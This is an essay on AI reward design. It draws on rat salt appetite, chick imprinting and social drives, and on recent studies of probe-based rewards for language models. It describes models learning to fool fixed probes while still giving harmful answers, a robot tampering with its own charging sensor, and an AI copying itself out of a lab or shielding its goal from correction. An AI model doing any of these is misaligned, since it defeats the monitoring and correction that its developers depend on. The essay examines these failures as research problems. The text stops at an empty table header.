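De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent models the corridor as four squares long, but it turns out to have five. The agent can detect when it is at either end but can't tell the squares in between apart. The program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, so the goal carried over. It matched the middle square of the five about equally with the second and third of the old squares.

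If the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, the same mapping would make the fourth of the five squares worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5. But the designer might have wanted the third square from the left, and nothing in either model would show that. The mapping preserved the original goal because a sensor marks the end of the corridor. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

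Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an imaginary AI with unlimited computing power and a goal that looks precise, which is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the programmers treat carbon atoms as basic objects and the AI later discovers nuclear physics, it needs a rule for which arrangements of smaller particles count as carbon. A chemist could supply that rule today, but it is hard to supply before anyone knows what the AI will discover.

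John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes a more general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about how trees, cars and other people really are, but these are *latent variables*, which a mind infers from what it senses. An AI that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds may conclude that they prefer massacres to stay out of the news. For some values, such as a wish for ghosts to be happy, there may be no fact about how things really are. An AI that adopts a person's world model inherits the person's mistakes, but the AI's own model may not contain the variables the person cares about.

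The pointers problem is working out what, if anything, a latent variable in one model corresponds to in the world or in another model. Wentworth thinks some variables clearly correspond to something. For example, even an alien with a very different world model could notice trees, because it could learn about other trees by examining one.

The rat's genome had an easier task, since sodium exists and the tongue detects it. Also, when the rat's world model changes, the taste of salt retrains Byrnes's predictor on whatever the model now contains, whereas de Blanc's program has to translate the goal from the old model to the new one.

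### A robot whose battery has never run low

An engineer could copy this arrangement with a detector that is reliable in at least some situations, a predictor that learns to predict the detector's output from the AI's internal activity, and a fixed rule that turns the prediction into reward. The predictor would have to keep learning.

A delivery robot, for example, might learn a map of a building from its cameras, so that no engineer knows which internal activity represents a charging alcove. A sensor on its charging contacts reads 1 when current flows in and 0 otherwise. For the first month, staff fit a fresh battery every night. The robot sometimes brushes against a charger on its rounds. Charging a full battery overheats it, so the fixed rule treats this charging as bad.

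The predictor learns to estimate how likely current is to flow in the next few seconds. After a month, its estimate is 0.9 for the alcove and 0.04 for the lift lobby. The rule multiplies the estimate by −0.5 when the battery is full and by +3 when it is low, then subtracts 0.3 for any trip, while staying put scores 0.

| Battery | Go to the alcove | Go to the lift lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Full | −0.3 − 0.45 = −0.75 | −0.3 − 0.02 = −0.32 |
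| Low | −0.3 + 2.7 = +2.4 | −0.3 + 0.12 = −0.18 |

One night the staff forget the battery, and the robot heads for the alcove even though every charge it has had was bad. A robot with only a stored value for the alcove would have stayed away.

The engineer can also avoid a limit that rats seem to have. A new need changed the rats' last action before a reward, but not the action before that. If the robot can imagine the end of a ten-minute route, the engineer can run the predictor on the imagined alcove and use the result to evaluate the whole plan.

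Suppose an update gives the robot a better world model. The old predictor, applied to the new model's internal activity, gives 0.1 for the alcove and 0.6 for the lobby, so a robot with a low battery would wait in the lobby until its battery ran out. But if the engineers have kept the camera recordings and the contact sensor's readings, they can play the recordings through the new model and fit the predictor again. They don't need to know how either model represents a charger. For a goal with a good detector, refitting the predictor seems to avoid the ontological crisis de Blanc described, provided the sensor still measures what matters.

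It is less obvious *when* the predictor should learn. If the robot thinks about the alcove while it is in the lobby, no current flows. A predictor that learned from that moment would start to predict less current whenever the robot thought of chargers, and the robot would lose interest in planning a trip to one.

Byrnes discusses a similar problem in *Reward Function Design*. The genome can build a circuit that recognises the sight of a large spider, but your senses cannot detect one behind you. If a predictor learned at every moment, you would soon feel fine whenever you closed your eyes. He suggests that some predictors learn only when an innate cue is present. He thinks the one that detects other people learns from faces, voices and touch, and that when these cues are absent it stops learning but still responds. That would help explain why most people do not gradually stop caring about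 friends they cannot see.

The salt predictor cannot work quite like that, because an animal should eventually stop being drawn to a lever that no longer brings brine. For the robot, a sensible compromise might be to learn only when it has driven up to something. The engineer has to make this choice separately for each goal.

### Concepts first, goals afterwards

Developers of large language models already follow roughly the same order as the rat. They first train a model to predict text, which teaches it many concepts, and then train it to behave as they want.

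Ideally, people would judge every answer in the second stage. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) explains that this costs too much, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a *reward model*, usually another language model, to predict people's judgements. The human judgement corresponds to the taste of salt, and the reward model to the predictor. Because many different rules fit a limited set of judgements, a reward model may learn to predict that people will prefer long or flattering answers, and the language model will then learn to produce them.

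The rat's taste receptor is also a more reliable source of reward than a human judge, who sees only the answer. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are equivalent if the reward function depends only on behaviour, because it can then penalise only the lies that are detected. He calls such reward functions "behaviorist" and argues that a capable agent trained on them will learn to avoid getting caught. He is mainly concerned with future agents that learn as brains do, though he extends the argument to language models if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning.

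The salt predictor responds to what the rat perceives or thinks about, so it is not behaviourist in this sense. A readout of whether a language model believes what it is writing could, in principle, distinguish lying from getting caught lying.

### Reward from a model's internal activity

Such a readout is usually done with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect one thing. Some quantities are surprisingly easy to read. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) averaged the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model over each attempt at a mathematics problem. A linear classifier could then tell correct reasoning from incorrect about 80 per cent of the time. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) used a linear readout to estimate value during reinforcement learning, so its readout is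 more like Byrnes's valence predictor. The estimates correlated at 0.83 with the true values, better than those of any of the seven larger neural networks the researchers tried.

Prasad and colleagues built a system much closer to the salt predictor. They wanted Gemma 3, a twelve-billion-parameter language model from Google, to make fewer false claims. Their detector was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that checked claims by searching the web. They trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. One pair of probes found doubtful claims in Gemma's answers. Gemma then had to maintain, retract or correct each claim, and a second pair scored its retractions and corrections. The reward was that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic.

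The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 points of this came from a change in Gemma's own habits, as it made fewer false claims unprompted. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Gemma made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so the improvement did not come from making fewer claims. The final scores also relied on Gemini's verdicts, although the researchers audited them by hand.

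The main attraction was the low cost. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 to have Gemini check everything. This is a good practical reason to copy the salt mechanism, since the expensive check is only needed for a sample and the probe extends it to everything else.

### Whether concepts sit in readable places

A probe has to find its concept among thousands of artificial neurons. For several years most researchers believed in *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. He counted a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about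 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the estimate depends on how weak activity is treated and what counts as a single job.

His colleagues found supporting evidence in a different Qwen model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that excite a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, shows how many neurons would have to be read. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. That result does not contradict the 90 per cent estimate, which inneratom-ai has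 not yet tested.

Anthropic's study looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. It also shows why this might not help someone who wants to specify a goal. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron has a single function, but a reward attached to it would not be about either religion or computer security.

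What a neuron detects can also change. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". If a fixed connection linked such a neuron to a reward, the rewarded concept would gradually change too. This is a reason to keep retraining the readout even if each neuron detects only one concept at a time.

A predictor can learn from patterns that people cannot read. Readability matters more to an engineer checking what the predictor has learned. But Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and similar methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random connections, so a successful probe does not establish that the network uses the concept.

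If neurons are readable, an engineer might choose the right ones directly instead of using the detector. Shone and Dunlap tried this with harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a source of correct answers still helps.

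### New needs and new situations

The lever experiment put rats in a new state of need but showed them a familiar lever, so it hardly tests how a salt predictor would respond to something the rat had never seen. An AI's readout will often have to respond to unfamiliar things, especially if the AI is good at thinking of unusual plans.

Prasad and colleagues' probes give a modest example in which only the conditions of use changed. The probes did well on held-out data, but they missed 44 per cent of the false claims when they monitored the trained model as it wrote, partly because they now had to find the claims themselves.

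Continued retraining is good enough for a robot that drives to the wrong alcove, but Byrnes argues that some mistakes can't be corrected afterwards. If an AI plans to copy itself out of the laboratory, retraining it after it has done so is too late. Prasad and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach, in which the system runs the more compute-intensive detector whenever the probe's output is uncertain. This would catch many errors, but not those the probe makes with high confidence.

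Generalising beyond the detector is also the mechanism's purpose. Judged only by what the eye detects, fear of a spider behind you is a false alarm. If an engineer trained away every response that the detector did not confirm, the AI would be left with a goal about the detector.

### Training that pulls the readout from its target

Rewarding an AI for a low score on a probe reinforces any change that lowers the score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this with language models that would answer harmful requests. When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the models' activations moved to the harmless side of its boundary, but the harmful answers continued. Harmful answers became much rarer when the researchers updated the probe after each step, using the same labelled examples run through the current model. This is the same remedy as replaying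 old recordings for the robot.

The models seldom refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them as harmless ones. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, on the grounds that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish. This answer satisfied the training signal, which required only that answers be harmless.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fixed probe can fail. Lowering the probe's score is useful only if it changes what the model writes, but training can also lower the score by changing the model's internal activity while it writes the same thing. Engineers can remove the direct pressure towards this by not passing the training signal back through the probe, though the internal activity may still shift as the model learns.

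A stricter solution is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the new model's text. The new model can then improve its score only by writing something different. In Fel and colleagues' tests on harmful requests, this produced less harmful answers than the continuously updated probes they tried, at the same level of general usefulness. Prasad and colleagues also used a frozen copy and found no sign that Gemma had learned to fool the probes, though they say longer training might change this. I expect a frozen copy to judge less well as the new model learns concepts that the copy cannot represent.

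The concept usually survives training even when the original probe stops working. Fel and colleagues found that a freshly fitted linear probe could recover it in most settings. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tracked a probe for whether a problem's answer can be derived while the model underwent reinforcement learning that did not target the probe. In ten runs that collapsed into bluffing, the old probe still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones 92 to 99 per cent of the time. But its average score for underivable problems had risen above the original cutoff, so it would have classified most of them as derivable.

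A probe that still works after further training is good evidence of robustness only if the training substantially changed the model. In an early run for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes worked almost perfectly after reinforcement learning, but the models' internal activity had barely changed, so the researchers left these models out of their conclusions.

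The meaning of a surviving concept is also uncertain. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained a model against a toxicity probe but could not determine whether this had removed toxic reasoning or only stopped it from showing in the output.

Rats probably face less of this pressure, if their world model learns mainly by predicting what comes next and not by satisfying the need circuit. People may face more. Byrnes thinks that we get a small reward from merely imagining a friend's approval, and that many people do this thousands of times a day. Imagining salt is presumably less rewarding for a rat, because its tongue keeps signaling that no salt is there.

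### Tampering with the detector

Unlike a rat, which cannot redesign its taste buds, a capable robot might tamper with its own sensor. It could run a wire from its battery to its charging contacts, so that the sensor reads 1 although the battery gains no charge.

At first the robot would have little reason to do this, because its predictor has learned only from chargers and might give the imagined wire a score of 0.1. But a loose wire could touch the contacts by accident. If each such event moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards 1, the score rises to 0.28 after one event and 0.90 after ten. The retraining that keeps the goal attached to chargers when the world model changes would also attach it to the wire.

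Byrnes calls this the problem of under-sculpting and over-sculpting an AI's desires. If the desires fit the reward function too closely (over-sculpting), the AI will exploit every error in that function. If the fitting stops too early (under-sculpting), the AI keeps whatever misunderstandings it had at that point. Byrnes suggests pausing the updates in particular situations, as with the predictor for other people, but says he has no elegant solution.

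A second sensor that measures the battery's charge level would help the robot, because the wire does not raise that level. The engineer could then count a charge only if both sensors detect it. Rats have a slower check of this kind, since signals from the gut or blood also affect how much salt they drink. However, an AI that understood both sensors could interfere with both.

An AI that could tamper with its detector might choose not to, because it has come to care about charging. Byrnes points out that many people avoid an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, even though their innate reward circuits would respond strongly to it. Some people with alcohol problems take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect change their own reward function to suit what they already value. But an AI might also change its reward function to protect a goal that its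 designers were still trying to correct.

### Giving the concept in words

A developer can instruct a language model to be honest, but nobody can tell a rat what salt is, and I think this is where the analogy is weakest. Training on human text ties many of a language model's concepts to words, so those concepts come with labels. Developers already use these labels. They write principles in a specification or constitution, and another language model turns them into a training signal, as a reader of Byrnes's post on reward design points out.

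But picking out a concept does not make it a goal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes asking the language model Qwen3-14B for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The model wrote the article, although it almost certainly had the concepts of dinosaurs and falsehood. After training against probes for deception, the model objected that the claim was untrue.

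Asking a model for a judgment in words can also yield less information than probing its activations. Prasad and colleagues asked Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10, and compared these grades with the outputs of their probes on the same activations. When they used each method to pick the best of 256 attempts, the probes' picks succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on Gemini's verdicts and Gemma had only its instructions. Still, it suggests that Gemma's activations contained useful information that was missing from its written grades.

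Written instructions can also supply the labels for training a probe. Gemini reached its verdicts by following written instructions, so in that experiment a language model took the place of the taste bud. An engineer could do the same for many concepts that have no physical sensor, but the probe would learn any mistake that the language model made consistently. The method can also label only concepts that people have words for. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might not fit into a premodern thinker's model of the world at all. An advanced AI could likewise have concepts that don't fit into its human instructors' model of the world.

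## Goals that no sensor detects

The tongue detects sodium and a contact sensor detects charging current, so a predictor of either has something to learn from. Nothing in a rat, a person or a robot responds as directly to honesty. Yet people care about honesty, fairness and the welfare of others, and these are much closer than salt to what developers want an AI to care about. There is a simple argument that Byrnes's mechanism cannot reach such goals:

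1. A hardwired circuit can reward a learned concept for its own sake only through a predictor that responds when the concept is active.
2. The predictor must learn from a ground-truth signal, which comes from a detector that responds to the thing itself at least some of the time.
3. Salt has such a detector, but honesty, fairness and another's welfare do not.
4. This mechanism alone therefore cannot attach reward to honesty, fairness or another's welfare.

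The words "for its own sake" matter in the first step because ordinary reinforcement learning can give value to any concept that regularly comes before a reward. A child whose parents praise truthful answers will come to like giving them. But Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* (2025) that such a desire lasts only while the thing desired keeps predicting reward. If lying starts to bring more reward, the child's preference should change. The argument concerns goals that would persist even when the rewards change, as the salt rule persisted through fifty disgusting squirts of brine.

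### Why the genome cannot look a concept up

The best-known defence of the first two steps is *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), by Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees but cannot know before training how the AI will represent them. He infers that the genome cannot specify a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about a particular subject, such as death, their family, cheating on a partner, or money already wasted on a failing project.

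Turner thinks at least one of three things must be true: the genome solved this problem in a way that engineers could copy, it solved it in a way they could not copy, or it never solved it and shapes most human values indirectly. Turner favours the third.

Turner argues that what makes people care about others cannot be a circuit that looks for the concept "person" in a fixed place in the brain. Such a circuit would spare the genome from having to search for the concept, but only if the concept developed in roughly the same place in every brain. The brains of people who are blind from birth develop a very different layout, so the circuit would miss the concept, yet these people still care about others in the usual way.

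This is a good argument against a fixed address, but a circuit could also search for the right cells. A genome could encode a few compressed examples of a thing, and the brain could then find the cells that respond to them most strongly. Turner accepts that evolution might have found such a method, but puts the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at 3 per cent. Turner's earlier estimates were under 4 per cent and then 8 per cent. All three figures are judgements rather than the results of a calculation.

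Sodium appetite is a counterexample only to a strict reading of Turner's claim. Turner exempts anything the senses can detect directly, because sensory nerve cells are in predictable places, and the taste of salt clearly qualifies. The lever doesn't qualify, but if Byrnes is right, the salt predictor learns to respond to it. So an innate circuit can attach to a learned concept even if the genome doesn't specify where in the brain that concept is represented, provided that the concept regularly comes before something the senses detect.

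Only some items on Turner's list meet that condition. Relatives have faces, voices and smells, so a predictor could learn to respond to thoughts of them. But money already spent on a failing project looks and sounds like any other money, so a predictor would have nothing to learn from.

One critic, commenting on Turner's essay, argues that the genome can use more than the eyes and tongue. Long before animals had a cortex, they had circuits that regulated hunger, fear and mating. As the cortex learned to predict the bodily states that those circuits control, its concepts became connected to the circuits. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear. Turner replied that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that these connections give the genome access to abstract concepts.

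The critic's point adds bodily reactions to the list of possible ground-truth signals, since a racing heart can train a predictor just as a taste can. It doesn't weaken the second step, because the body's reaction is still a detector. It also doesn't provide a detector for honesty unless lying already produces a bodily reaction, and we would then have to explain where that reaction came from.

### The goal that evolution never gave anyone

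In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, Byrnes wrote that the genome was "trying" to give rats the goal of eating salt when they were short of it, and had succeeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in a comment that this was technically false. Natural selection favoured only *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly how many copies of an animal's genes reach later generations through its own offspring and its relatives. The rats have no concept of that. They inherited complicated machinery that happened to help their ancestors, and it looks like a simple goal to people because people have similar machinery.

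Byrnes replied that he was comparing the AI programmer to the genome, which contains rules for steering a brain that learns on its own. Yudkowsky compares the programmer to evolution, which shapes the whole brain by trial and error and never specifies a goal. The two comparisons are compatible, because evolution selected genes that make rats seek salt without making fitness itself a goal. Which comparison suits AI depends on how much of the system a developer writes deliberately and how much comes from a training process that nobody can read.

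Animals don't have genetic fitness as a goal, which seems to support the argument that they can't learn a goal no sensor detects. An animal doesn't live long enough for any sense organ to register how many copies of its genes will exist in ten generations, so nothing could train a predictor of fitness. Animals do have detectors for sugar, sex and salt, and they want all three.

However, fitness could be missing as a goal because evolution had no reason to install it, even if it could have. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024) suggests that an ancestor who wanted status and sex may have left more descendants than one who set out to maximise descendants. The absence of one goal cannot show whether it was impossible to install or just not useful, so cases in which evolution had a crude detector for a complicated target are more informative.

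### A crude template and a learned mother

A chick must stay near its mother, but its genome can't encode the features of an individual hen. In *filial imprinting*, the chick learns the features of a conspicuous object it sees soon after hatching, then follows that object and avoids others. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports that 15 minutes of exposure can be enough. The object is usually the mother, but in laboratories chicks also become attached to plastic cylinders.

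In *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019) tested what chicks prefer to approach before they have seen anything. They hatched chicks in total darkness and played them rhythmic sounds about a day later, because the preference appears only after some general stimulation. At two days old, each chick spent half an hour in a running wheel between two stuffed animals, and the researchers measured how far it ran towards each.

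| Choice | Chicks that ran further towards the first | Average share of running towards the first |
|---|---|---|
| Intact hen or scrambled hen | 10 of 12 | 63% |
| Intact chick or scrambled chick | 8 of 10 | 60% |
| Duck with head visible or duck with head covered | 10 of 11 | 66% |
| Polecat with head visible or polecat with head covered | 7 of 14 | 50% |

The scrambled hen was a box covered with small pieces of a real hen, so it had the same colours and textures but no recognisable body. The ducks show that the head matters, because both had the same amount of body covered.

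A duck also fits the template, so the template is not specific to hens. It may not be limited to birds either. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, describes earlier work in which chicks approached a stuffed polecat, an animal that preys on them. Rosa-Salva and colleagues suspect that fear of the predator cancelled out the attraction in their own test. With 14 chicks, they could also have missed a weak preference. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, found that newly hatched chicks also approach things that are red or large.

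Learning supplies the detail, apparently in a separate part of the brain. McCabe reports that damage to one region of the chick's forebrain abolishes a learned preference for a coloured box but only weakens a preference for a stuffed jungle fowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, so the innate attraction to the fowl must depend at least partly on other regions. Nobody has separated the innate and learned parts of the response to the salt lever as clearly.

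A chick can learn something more abstract than anything in its template. In another experiment that McCabe describes, ducklings spent about half an hour with a moving object made of two parts that either matched or differed. They then chose between two new objects, one with matching parts and one with mismatched parts, and preferred the kind they had followed. An innate attraction had become attached to a relation, such as sameness, that no simple template describes. Abstractness alone therefore does not prevent this attachment, at least when the animal can see examples.

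A reader of Turner's essay calls this *proxy matching*. A crude innate circuit picks out roughly the right thing at a particular stage of development, and the more accurate learned concept then takes over. Turner replied that imprinting depends on things the senses detect, which the essay had exempted from its argument. Both are right, because the innate circuit detects only a crude shape, but the chick becomes attached to one particular hen.

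The taste of salt can correct the salt predictor throughout life, but in imprinting, a chick's attachment normally becomes fixed early, after which the chick avoids other objects. Without this early fixing, a detector that attracts chicks to any large bird would keep drawing them away from their mother. Early fixing also makes the first error hard to undo. Chicks that first become attached to a green ball can come to prefer a blue one after long exposure to it, but they tend to go back to the green one.

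Imprinting therefore weakens the third step of the argument. A goal does not need an accurate detector if the right object is nearly always the first to fit a crude one. This condition holds on a farm but not in a laboratory full of plastic cylinders. An engineer can control what an AI meets early in training, so the method might work for a goal like "follow this person". It is harder to see how it would work for honesty, which has no shape or movement that a crude detector could pick up.

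### Reading another's feelings from one's own

We can't observe another creature's welfare directly, only signs of it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes how the brain might use those signs to make one person's happiness rewarding to another. The proposal extends the salt predictor in several steps.

First, a predictor of other people learns from innate detectors for faces, voices and touch. It then signals to the hardwired circuits when the current thought is about another person.

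A second predictor learns about feelings, using signals from the person's own body as the correct answers. Whenever someone is tense, their cortex represents the feeling of tension while their brainstem registers their racing heart, and the predictor learns to predict the heart signal from the cortex's representation. This prediction is redundant for the person's own tension, since the brainstem already receives the heart signal, but the same predictor can later respond to someone else's tension.

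Suppose Zoe walks in looking tense. Byrnes thinks that when an observer notices her, their attention shifts away from their own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, the part of the cortex that represents feelings settles on tension, because that fits Zoe. The predictor responds just as it would to the observer's own tension. But the flag is on, so the hardwired circuit treats the predictor's output as information about Zoe.

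A rule can then turn Zoe's feelings into reward. Byrnes suggests that it depends on whether the observer regards her as a friend or an enemy, and on how much is at stake. As a made-up example, multiply all three:

reward = (friend or enemy) × (importance) × (how good the other person seems to feel)

If Zoe is a friend (+1), the meeting matters moderately (0.5) and she seems unhappy (−0.6), the reward is 1 × 0.5 × −0.6 = −0.3, and the observer has a reason to help her. If she is an enemy (−1), the reward is +0.3, and the observer feels spite. As with salt, the prediction stays the same while a separate factor reverses its effect.

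This would make the third step of the argument wrong about welfare, because each person's own feelings would provide the missing ground truth. But it works only for feelings. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the brainstem cannot use that information because it has no signal for saxophones. Byrnes concludes that innate social drives cannot respond directly to what other people see or think.

### How much of this is established

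Byrnes says he is less confident about the later parts of his sketch. He is sure about the innate detectors and the predictors and fairly confident about the brief shift of attention, but he considers the rule about friends and enemies speculative. A 2026 preprint version still presents the whole account as a sketch.

The evidence is much stronger for the early parts of the sketch than for the later ones. Rosa-Salva and colleagues' chicks had never seen an animal, so their preference for heads was unlearned, and the researchers cite similar findings in newborn babies. Nearly all animals also treat their own species differently from others. For the later parts, Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose a path in a maze that helped another rat, or freed a trapped rat they were friendly with. But he adds that rats might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which would not require them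 to use their own feelings. In a discussion under *Social drives 2* (2025), he says that nobody has yet found the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies.

An experiment modelled on the salt lever could test why rats help each other. A rat would learn, alone, that a certain light comes before a mild shock. Later it would see a silent companion under the light, and could switch the light off by pressing a bar. It should press if rats use their own feelings to judge a companion's, but not if they help only because of squeaks. In the first case, it should also press less for an empty cage under the same light, which is an important control because the rat might dislike the light itself.

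Even if the sketch is correct, the reward depends on how another person *seems* to feel, and it occurs only while one is thinking about them. Byrnes lists the errors this would cause. People can feel sorry for teddy bears and feel nothing for slaves. They can look away from a suffering friend, which stops the unpleasant signal as effectively as helping does. They may also be tempted to slip an unhappy person a drug that would cheer them up, whether or not the person wants it. An AI with such a drive would care about something close to people's welfare, but some of the actions that satisfied the drive would be terrible for people.

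### How honesty can matter without a detector

Byrnes thinks the same circuit explains why people want approval. When someone makes eye contact, they are nearly always thinking about the person they are looking at. If the circuit responds most strongly at those moments, it will mainly reward making someone feel good. In *Social drives 2*, he calls this *approval reward*, in contrast to the *sympathy reward* for other people's happiness in general.

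Honesty can gain value this way even though no sensor detects it. If someone's friends admire honesty, being honest wins their approval, and even imagining that approval is slightly rewarding. This could keep a person honest when nobody is watching. But the person values honesty because their friends do, and Byrnes writes that the same drive for approval can make people ruthless, tidy or good at skateboarding, depending on whom they admire. It can also lead them to flatter others, hide problems and lie, since a pleasing lie wins approval too.

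Other researchers explain moral behaviour without any special circuit for reading feelings. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history by acting as ordinary reward and punishment. A toddler could learn to value smiles because they come before food and comfort, and could then learn to value whatever makes adults smile. This account is simpler than Byrnes's and requires the genome to specify less.

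*Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a view in which the genome plays a larger role, giving people a dedicated psychological system for learning the rules around them, obeying those rules and punishing people who break them. If this is right, children would adopt rules that nobody has ever rewarded them for following.

Accounts based on approval have trouble explaining punishment. A reader of *Social drives 2* asked why anyone would start punishing rule-breakers to win approval in a society where nobody yet did so. Byrnes answered that people first get angry with those who make their lives worse, for example a sister who wants sushi when they want pizza. Observers learn that anger at something suggests caring about its opposite. Someone can then win approval from honest people by getting angry at a liar. Byrnes admits that he has not worked out how a disagreement turns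 a friend into an enemy. His story is plausible, but a dedicated norm system would explain the same behaviour more directly.

These accounts are hard to tell apart by watching adults, because all three predict that people mostly follow the norms of those around them. They differ most over what happens when approval stops. If approval is an ordinary learned reward, a norm that no longer brings approval should fade. On Byrnes's account, the norm might last because people can still imagine the approval of friends they have left behind. A norm system could also preserve it. Studying very young children would be more useful, because they have had less time to learn to value signs of approval such as smiles.

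None of the three accounts includes an innate detector for honesty. Even the dedicated norm system responds to whatever rules are common locally. So the third step of the no-detector argument is probably right about honesty, and the fourth step is right that the salt mechanism alone could not make people value it. The mechanism may still supply the first link, a reward for approval, and other people supply the rest.

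### Social status as a counterexample

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that evolution installed at least one abstract goal in humans, social status. The signs of status vary widely between cultures and keep changing, yet people recognise them and may spend decades on a career to acquire them. People also seek prestige on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. The essay contrasts this with men's sexual preferences, which seem to be for visible features, since learning that an attractive woman is infertile does not make her less attractive.

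Byrnes replied that the desire for status begins with the reactions of people who are physically present, then spreads to similar situations such as online conversations. He thinks some social goals can arise this way, but that the goal of inclusive genetic fitness could not. If so, status is another case in which a predictor learned from a detector responds to situations far beyond those the detector can sense, as a salt predictor would if it made a rat plan a journey to the sea.

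It is also unclear whether evolution hit a target at all. We may be using the word "status" for whatever people turn out to want from one another, in which case it is unsurprising that they want it. One reader of the essay separates four claims that it combines. People use their understanding of the world to pursue status, and they make long-term plans for it. It is much less clear that their various status-related desires serve a single purpose, or that this purpose matches anything specified beforehand.

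An engineer needs the last of these most. A brain can develop a lifelong ambition starting from a few facial expressions, which is encouraging because it means a learned goal can go well beyond its original detector. But an engineer who wants an AI to be honest has chosen the goal in advance, and an AI that energetically pursued a similar goal instead would not be good enough.

### What could replace a detector in an AI

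If a goal has no sensor, an engineer training a predictor for it must get the correct answers from somewhere else. The three obvious sources each pass on different errors to the predictor.

**Human labels.** People can mark answers as honest or dishonest, and a predictor can learn from the marks. Random mistakes do little harm because they tend to cancel out over many examples, but consistent mistakes teach the predictor the wrong pattern. Suppose judges miss one false answer in five. If they miss them because they are tired, the predictor can still learn roughly what a false answer looks like. If they miss the confident, well-written ones, it learns to classify those as honest, and collecting ten times as many labels will only reinforce the error. This is the AI version of approval reward, with the same incentive to please. The problem gets worse as the AI becomes better than its judges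 at the subject.

**Written principles.** A developer can write down what honesty requires and have a language model apply it to each case. People can read and argue about a principle, which they cannot do with a million separate labels. But the wording can be too loose or too strict. "Never state a falsehood" permits a misleading selection of true facts, and "never mislead anyone" seems to forbid surprise parties. The model has to interpret the principles in such cases, so its mistakes in interpretation affect the labels. A drafting mistake also does more damage than one careless judgement, because it affects every case the principle covers.

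**The model's own understanding of a word.** A developer could reward a language model for acting in ways that it would describe as honest. The model's concept of honesty may handle new cases better than a short list of rules, but it also includes common mistakes about honesty and looser uses of the word, as in "an honest mistake". A more serious problem is that the model grades its own behaviour. If it doesn't notice that a sentence is misleading while writing it, it probably won't notice while grading it. Training can also change the concept, so that the model calls more of its behaviour honest without behaving any better.

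Developers can combine the three, which helps most if their errors are unrelated. Human judges might catch a misleading answer that a model approved. Written principles add less protection if the same model interprets them, because the principles and the model's judgement will then tend to fail together. Checking facts, where possible, is better than any of the three because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of honesty. For example, someone can check whether a cited document exists.

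### Which goals are easiest to attach

Evidence from animals suggests that attachment works best when the outcome is close, the cue is distinctive and a dedicated sense detects the result. The table uses these conditions to rank some possible AI goals from easiest to hardest. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could change places.

| Goal | What could serve as ground truth | When it arrives | Main source of error |
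|---|---|---|---|
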